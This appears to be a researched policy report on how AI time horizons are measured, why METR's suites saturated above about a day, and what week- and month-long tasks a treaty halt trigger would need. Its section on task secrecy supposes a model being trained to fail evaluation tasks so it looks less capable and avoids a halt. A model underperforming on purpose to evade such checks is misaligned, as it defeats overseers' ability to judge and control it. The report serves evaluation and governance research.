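# Building and maintaining week- and month-long tasks for measuring AI time horizons under a treaty

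## What would a treaty need a set of long tasks to measure?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of rising horizons spread widely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. If such calls led to a treaty, its drafters would have to define when development must stop. An obvious option is to halt specified development once any model's horizon passes a set number of hours, such as 167 (one working month).

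*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, points out that an accurate reading at a given length needs many tasks of about that length, on which the model succeeds at about the stated rate. A halt trigger set at one month therefore needs month-long tasks. Someone has to design each task, skilled people have to be timed working through it, and a program or a judge has to be able to mark it. The longest task in the 2025 paper took 30 hours.

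### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each, such as repairing a deliberately scrambled language model. The team also wrote 66 short tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take between one and thirty seconds; one is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password. A program scores every task.

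The next step is to determine how long each task takes people. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, put them in the same computing environment as the models, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and the 2025 paper used more than 800 of them, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. Where no baseline succeeded, researchers estimated the length. In RE-Bench, everyone instead had eight hours, and the pass mark was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

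Next the model attempts every task several times, eight in the original study, inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and hands back the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the passes and fails:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and b that best match the model's record, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so the 50% point read off in the last step is h. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b).

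Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6. For a 40-hour task, the bracket is 4 − 5.32, or −1.32, and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. For a 167-hour task, it gives 12%. The formula can also give the horizon for a chosen success rate. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.386/b), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. Here that is 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With other slopes, the same 16-hour horizon implies quite different success rates.

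| Task's human time | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (working week) | 37% | 31% | 21% |
| 167 hours (working month) | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% horizon | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 6.1 hours |

These three models would appear at the same height on METR's chart, yet their predicted success on a month-long project differs sevenfold. So a treaty would have to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours. At a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of one working month has a 50% horizon of nearly five working months. The two horizons are 2.3 doublings apart, which would take roughly eight months at the late-2026 pace of one doubling every 3.6 months reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

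A 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks the model always solves, tasks it always fails and tasks on which its results vary, rather than an even chance at every task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all fails, but 83% are.

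Their formal definition, unlike the everyday one, specifies the distribution D from which tasks are drawn. Let p(t) be the model's chance of success on a task from D that takes a human time t. The model's q-horizon is the t at which p(t) equals q, provided that p falls steadily as t grows. Two suites drawn from different kinds of work can therefore give the same model two different horizons, both correct, so a treaty that specified 167 hours without naming the suite would leave the quantity undefined.

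### What counts as one long task

METR treats a task as a coherent piece of work that cannot be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each and be done in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few facts does not count as one long task for the same reason. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

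This rules out the easiest way of building long tasks, which is to join short ones together. Such a task would measure how reliably a model does one-hour work, without showing whether it could keep a month-long project coherent. It would still look hard, because a model that solves each one-hour problem 99% of the time would get a thousand in a row right only about once in 23,000 tries.

The definition gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. In the January note, METR observes that most projects that take people months involve other people, whereas every task in its suite at that time was self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do three years' work with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite included such feedback. Designers of month-long tasks would have to choose between the two meanings.

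Two points about the horizon are misread often enough to matter in a negotiation. First, the horizon describes how difficult the work is and does not directly measure how long the AI runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete; at five times human speed, a 40-hour task takes eight hours. An agent that runs for a week on something easy has not shown a one-week horizon. Second, the person in the definition is skilled but new to the job, more like a freelancer than a long-standing employee. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The difference probably shrinks for long tasks, because getting to know the code takes up a smaller share of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability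 to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language summary of the paper, makes this point about a related set of software tasks.

### Why weeks and months

Kwa and colleagues were already interested in one-month tasks in 2025, for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to settle in and start being useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a workplace as a person does. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such an AI, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm.

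For a treaty that halts AI development, the most important ability to measure is automating AI research. Progress in AI depends mainly on computing power and researchers' time. A model that can do a researcher's work adds to that time, so the next model arrives sooner and can add even more. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours, and that automation would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon.

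Events since then fit that expectation fairly well. Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the leading models at about a working week. That month METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The study covers only one company and the interval is wide. If it is right, though, the feedback is already under way at horizons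 of about a week, and a trigger set at a month could come after the process it was meant to prevent has begun. A working month is only two doublings above a working week, or about seven months away at the current pace.

### Does length indicate danger?

Task length is an indirect sign of danger, and METR itself has criticized it as a measure. Time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. In follow-up research, METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and in the January note one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes. Results from a software suite are therefore weak evidence about, for example, laboratory work on weapons, but better evidence about AI research, much of which is software work.

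Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored theirs on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After adjusting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Performance improved as fast on messier tasks as on tidy ones, which gives some support to using the trend. But models still lag behind people on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in 2026 to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, the article reports.

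How far this weakens the case for a trigger depends on how AI would become dangerous. A long horizon on checkable tasks could be a false alarm if AI research can speed up only when models choose good research directions, but not if people can supply the directions while models do the engineering. The Anthropic assessment supports the second possibility, though not decisively.

Choosing which success rate to measure is also difficult. METR notes that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. The required rate may be lower for catastrophic misuse, since someone who can check the result and try again does not need 98%. But retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it.

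Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. They see no reason in principle why longer tasks should behave more regularly. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month, a model could cross that range with little real gain in ability. A model could also improve a good deal while its horizon seems stuck at a week, if difficulty rises steeply there.

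### What existing proposals use as a trigger

The detailed proposals for a halt rely on limits on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and confine any cluster of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to monitored buildings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also bases its "pause button" on a compute threshold.

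Compute is useful to regulate because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. But nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and better algorithms keep raising what a fixed amount can do. A horizon trigger would track ability more directly, but someone must train the model before anyone can test it, and the parties must then agree about the test. A treaty could combine the two by using a measured horizon to decide when the limits on compute tighten.

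No international agreement in force appears to use a time horizon, or any other measured capability, to trigger a halt. Company policies come closest. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. But a company can rewrite its policy, and rival governments don't have to accept its measurements.

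### Five requirements for a treaty-grade suite

A suite of tasks is treaty-grade if a state would accept a burdensome obligation based on its result, even when a rival helped produce that result. The suite would need tasks long enough for the time horizons being measured, defensible estimates of how long those tasks take humans, secrecy, credibility with rival states, and new tasks to replace old ones.

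Reach means having enough tasks around the trigger length, and preferably beyond it. The second version of METR's suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version (METR, 2026). None is longer than 30 hours, and METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A one-month trigger would require much longer tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a model whose horizon is one working month (167 hours) still succeeds on one in five tasks of 828 hours, or about five working months. If the suite ended at 167 hours, it would cover only the part of that model's curve where the success rate is 50% or higher, and evaluators would have to extrapolate the rest from the formula.

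The human completion times would have to hold up when a state disputes them. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, estimates that 80% of baselines from a single person fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task that one person finished in 167 hours might therefore have a true length of 56 hours, or of 500. A state that wanted to continue developing AI would argue that the tasks were shorter than rated, since that lowers its model's horizon, and its rival would argue the opposite. The treaty would need to specify in advance who counts as skilled, how much they may know beforehand, and how many of them must finish the task.

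Tasks also have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers can look more capable than it is. In the March note, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop was due to chance, given how few tasks were involved. If a treaty used the horizon to trigger a halt, leaked answers could cause a halt that the model's real ability did not justify. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt would be tempted to make its model look less capable, and if it had the tasks, it could train the model to fail them.

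A rival has to believe a result obtained on tasks it cannot read. Scher and colleagues expect so little trust between the United States and China that each would need to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests how difficult this is even when the parties cooperate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's safeguard was the right to disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. That may be enough for readers who trust METR, but probably not for a government asked to stop its own programme because of results on a foreign laboratory's hidden tasks.

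Finally, the suite needs harder tasks as models improve. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do within a year or two. The first suite came out in March 2025, and the warning about readings above 16 hours followed fourteen months later. Longer tasks make renewing the suite slower and more expensive. Timing a month-long task once takes one person a full month, during which the leading horizon grows by about a fifth if it doubles every 3.6 months.

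## Why did measurements become unreliable above about a day?

It is easy to see when most AI benchmarks have become saturated, meaning that their scores no longer separate the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, scores can hardly rise further.

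When a suite for measuring time horizons saturates, its estimates can keep rising while their margin of error grows, because a time horizon has no maximum. To place a model at 12 hours, evaluators need tasks that it solves and tasks that it fails. Once the model starts solving the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to show how high its horizon might be.

### How TH1.1 ran out

METR published TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. Its suite has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA, which take people only seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* notes that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human times measured in baselines. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26, or 84% of these long tasks. For the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a usable measured time at 29%. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks from the original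 suite's 14, but the number with measured times fell from six to five.

The extra tasks helped at first. The upper end of the 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one, TH1.1. But three weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, a wider margin than the old suite had given for Opus 4.5.

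METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws a new suite at random from the existing one (first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts), allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. Some draws include few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the fitted curve falls slowly and does not reach 50% until 60 hours or more.

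There were few such failures to draw. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

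METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about readings above 16 hours. That ceiling is about half the length of the suite's longest task, which is 30 hours. It is this low because the success curve has a slope of 0.6, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would still solve a 30-hour task 37% of the time. TH1.1 therefore had no tasks long enough that such a model would reliably fail them. METR replaced it with a new suite, TH2, in November.

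### How many long tasks are enough?

The margin of error depends strongly on the number of tasks. As a simplified example, suppose a suite has 30 tasks, all about as long as the model's horizon, so the model has a 50% chance of passing each, and each task yields one independent pass or fail. The standard error of the pass rate is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. In 95% of cases, the observed rate will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 18 points, of the true rate.

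The next step converts that error into hours. Near the 50% point, each doubling of task length changes the success rate by b/4, where b is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, that is 15 points per doubling. An error of 18 points therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings, which is a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With five tasks the standard error is 22 points, the 95% range is 44 points either way, and the horizon is uncertain by 2.9 doublings, a factor of 7.6. For n tasks the general result is:

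factor = 2^(3.92 / (b√n))

The slope of 0.6 is realistic. In its March note on modelling, METR fitted one slope to all models and corrected for errors in the human times. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, which together imply a slope of 0.58.

| Tasks near the horizon | 95% range, either way | Range for a true horizon of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
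| 5 | factor of 7.6 | 22 to 1,270 hours |
| 30 | factor of 2.3 | 73 to 380 hours |
| 125 | factor of 1.5 | 111 to 250 hours |
| 400 | factor of 1.25 | 133 to 209 hours |

With thirty month-long tasks, the measured horizon would be uncertain by about 1.2 doublings in either direction, which is more than four months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks, so narrowing it to about two months would take roughly 125.

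Real suites depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that widen the range. Evaluators have to estimate the slope from the same results as the horizon. If nearly all the tasks are shorter than the model's horizon, a long horizon with a shallow slope fits the results about as well as a shorter horizon with a steep one. Tasks also come in families of similar problems (about 80 families in TH1.1), so ten tasks from one family give less information than ten unrelated ones. With only five tasks, there is a one in 16 chance that the model passes all five or fails all five, and then these tasks alone give no finite estimate.

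Tasks shorter than a model's horizon provide some information about it, but the amount falls quickly as the tasks get shorter. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task provides about 30% as much information about the horizon as a 16-hour task does, and a one-minute task provides about 1%. This is why a suite of 228 tasks could leave such a wide interval. METR now runs each model six times on each task, which helps a little, but less than it seems to. A model usually passes every time or fails every time, so a sixth attempt adds much less information than another task would.

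The calculation also treats the human times as exact. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with uncertain times and found that the intervals for models' horizons widened by 14%. The change was modest because random errors in different tasks partly cancel out. But if every task's time were off in the same direction, by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, and adding more tasks would not correct the error. Counting failed baselines, which METR does not do, also raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

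A treaty that demanded very high reliability would need far more tasks. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### One set of results, several horizons

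Because there are so few failures to fix the upper part of the curve, the horizon also depends on how the analyst fits it. METR discovered this through its own mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting program penalized steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model's results lie mostly on the successful side of the curve, and a shallower curve through them reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a drop from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

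In the March note, published later that month, METR looks for other choices that matter as much. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep curve. The fitting procedure then produces a shallow one, which reaches 50% later. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper and reach 50% sooner.

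Measured horizons can also be too low. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured horizon of 59 minutes, even though it solved nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some used a different curve, some put less weight on surprising results, and some assumed no particular shape. Among the reasonable methods, estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of its 80% horizon differed by a factor of two. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The ordinary curve with one slope shared by all models predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate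 slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

Errors in task length can also bias horizons upward. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. A model that solves such tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. METR also added random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. The method is shaky because it extends a trend to a region with no data, and for frontier models in general METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

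| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, with the mistaken penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Standard curve, penalty removed | 12 hours |
| One slope for all models, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 51 minutes |
| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

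METR stresses that reasonable analysis choices generally produce estimates within the published interval, and it considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty. That is fairly reassuring for research, but a treaty has to turn the estimate into a yes-or-no decision. If the trigger for a halt had been ten hours in March 2026, the first two analyses in the table would have put Opus 4.6 over it and the other four would have put it under. A government that wanted to keep developing AI could have cited any of those four, and each has some merit.

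Fixing the method in the treaty would prevent such shopping around, but a treaty signed in February 2026 with METR's code attached would have locked in the mistaken penalty. The parties would need a procedure for correcting errors that neither side could use to move the result in its favour. They would also have to say which part of the interval counts. In early 2026 the interval for Opus 4.6 included 40 hours, so the model would have been covered by a rule that stopped development unless a model was clearly below a working week, but not by one that required the whole interval to be above a working week.

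Using a stricter success rate, such as 80%, doesn't avoid the problem. METR's alternative analyses mostly raised recent models' 80% horizons, in some cases to twice the published figure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) concludes that METR's 80% figures are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's curve doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR noted in January that comparisons between models are more reliable, since a quirk in the task suite tends to affect all models alike. But knowing that one model's horizon is twice another's doesn't show whether either exceeds a set number of hours.

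### Beyond the longest task

METR's standard curve also relies on a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, the assumption that Nguyen and Fithian dropped in their October 2026 study of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. In its place they used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which in this case could bend or flatten but never turn downwards. The simpler of their two statistical models is:

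log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each AI has its own ability α, but all share the slope β and the spline f, which converts human time into difficulty. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI and got no improvement. The shared spline is fitted to the results of all 26 AIs. The more elaborate version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, treats tasks from the same family as similar, and allows for repeated attempts that agree more often than chance would predict.

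To check the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the spline predicted better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The splines mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the splines and the straight line nearly coincide, so the study gives little reason to revise the frontier results of early 2026.

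A straight line fits the suite well as a whole, so a departure from it across almost four doublings of task length went unnoticed. The paper warns that the same could happen beyond 30 hours, where the trend may not be linear either. The usual checks on a linear fit would not detect the change, and finding it would require tasks of those lengths.

This matters for any trigger set beyond a suite's longest tasks. Suppose those tasks take 30 hours and a new model solves 80% of them. If the straight line continues, a slope of 1.0 gives a 50% horizon of 78 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives 149 hours and a slope of 0.4 gives 331 hours. With a trigger at 167 hours, development continues in the first two cases and stops in the third, although the model solves 80% of the longest tasks in all three. Evaluators would have to estimate the slope from shorter tasks, where a few careless failures can distort it.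 If difficulty levels off after 30 hours, even a correct slope would give a horizon that is too short.

Predicting when horizons will reach a month by extrapolating over time has a somewhat better basis. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so timing errors that badly distort a single horizon barely change the long-run growth rate. Every variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, the reanalysis did not test for one bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the growth rate itself could be wrong.

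Even so, the predicted date for a one-month horizon has kept getting earlier. In January 2026 METR still stood by a forecast of 2030, based on the long-run trend. In April Lee's extrapolation gave 2028, and the pace reported in November points to the middle of 2027. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 rose within two months from a median of 24 hours to more than 100 hours. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit equally well but gave different forecasts. For reaching a horizon of 125 years, steady exponential growth gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, while one form of accelerating growth gave July 2028 to March 2032.

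Such forecasts are good enough for deciding when month-long tasks need to be ready, since finishing the tasks a few months early does little harm. But the forecasts are a weak basis for ordering a halt, because a government that objected could choose a slower curve that fits the same data.

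## What tasks of a week or longer exist, and how have models done on them?

METR released TH2, its replacement for TH1.1, on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite, which had a limit of 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues present the results as evidence about publicly available models and the abilities that could speed up AI research. Faisal reports a one-week horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, a technology news site that counts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that have reached a week.

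### What a one-week horizon implies

A 40-hour horizon is far above the 16 hours at which TH1.1 became unreliable, so the estimate depends on the new tasks. If the slope of the success curve is still about 0.6, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, 50% of week-long tasks and 22% of month-long tasks. Under a treaty with a one-month trigger, that model would still be well short of the limit.

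How a treaty should use the figure "about a working week" depends on its margin of error. On TH1.1, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half to 2.3 times the estimate. An interval with those proportions around 40 hours would run from 21 to 91 hours, which excludes a working month. The interval for Opus 4.6, which came closer to saturating the suite, was much wider. Scaled to 40 hours in the same way, it would run from 18 to 220 hours, which includes a working month. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. METR's November report has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

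The one-week figure also covers only public models. Developers train and test models before releasing them, so a company may already have had a model with a longer horizon in November. If a laboratory's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones, they would have a horizon of about 71 hours at the reported pace. Under a treaty, testing models only on release would therefore tend to detect a crossing late.

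Even the public models reached a time horizon of a week sooner than many people expected. In her January forecast, Cotra, who now works at METR, put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2026 at about one in five. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by then.

### How fast horizons are growing

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than in METR's original long-run trend but close to the doubling time since 2024. The table below compares it with the doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The last column shows how long a model family would take, at each rate, to go from a one-week to a one-month horizon, which is 2.06 doublings.

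| Period and suite | Doubling time | From a week to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, first suite | 196 days | 13 months |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 11 months |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 9 months |
| Since 2024, first suite | 109 days | 7 months |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 6 months |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | 7 months |

The November figure gives no sign that growth has sped up or slowed since 2024. But part of any difference between suites comes from the tasks themselves. When METR moved from the first suite to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because the horizon estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. The estimate fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since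 it had no rigid rule for selecting them. TH2 differs more from its predecessor than TH1.1 did from the first suite, so the choice of tasks could affect its trend at least as much.

Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, allows a rough check on the new pace. METR put its horizon at five hours and 20 minutes on TH1.1. Getting from there to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at the reported pace, so models would reach a one-week horizon in early October 2026. This fits the report of a one-week horizon in November, but it confirms the pace only weakly, because the interval for Opus 4.5 allows 1.7 to 3.8 doublings and the two estimates come from different suites.

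### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November tests also included work whose quality no program can check. METR chose the tasks of designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments because they are relevant to automating AI research. Its own researchers scored the evaluation designs. Models fell short on both tasks.

Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, connects these results with how developers train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that score well. This works well when a program can check each answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Time-horizon suites favour checkable tasks for much the same reason, so they measure models mostly on the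 kind of work that training improves fastest. According to the article, the central question is how much of the progress in coding and mathematics carries over to the rest of research.

Judgment tasks are also difficult to turn into a measurement. When no model produces a useful design, the test can't distinguish a model that came close from one that was far off. This is the reverse of saturation and is just as uninformative. Even if none of a model's 30 independent designs is useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 9% or 10%. A developer with the money to generate hundreds of designs and the staff to pick out the good ones might find such a model quite helpful.

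The philosophy task is better in this respect, because people and models do the same job and evaluators can compare their scores. But somebody's opinion has to serve as the standard. If experts disagree about how good an argument is, part of a model's measured error comes from that disagreement, and evaluators would need several ratings of each argument to separate it from the model's own error.

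Expert marking also limits how many results evaluators can collect. They would need about 125 tasks near the trigger length to bring the error down to a factor of 1.5, according to the previous section's calculation. With six attempts at each task, one model would produce 750 pieces of work. One expert spending an hour on each would take four and a half working months to mark them, and the leading horizon would have more than doubled by then.

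Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. Faisal reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap in its own data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

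For a treaty, a model's failure on a test graded by experts is most useful as a caution about what a one-week horizon means. Such a test would make a poor trigger by itself, because a state under pressure to halt could say that the other side's experts had graded too generously, and rerunning a program would not settle the dispute.

### Tasks that are long in other ways

Many benchmarks now advertise "long-horizon" tasks, but they seldom mean hours of human work. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, list five other things the phrase can refer to:

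- the minimum number of effective actions
- the number of milestones that evaluators can check separately
- the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before
- how long the AI runs
- how much earlier text the model can see

These often rise together, but not always. A single command can change hundreds of files, and finding one obscure bug can take dozens of steps. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables is a lot of work, but its parts barely depend on each other. Moving an application to a new database format may take only four stages, but each depends on the one before.

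*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether the system remembers anything between sessions. A model with a short context can get through a task with thousands of steps if a program keeps summarizing the work so far. The number of steps or tokens in a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it would take a person an afternoon or a month.

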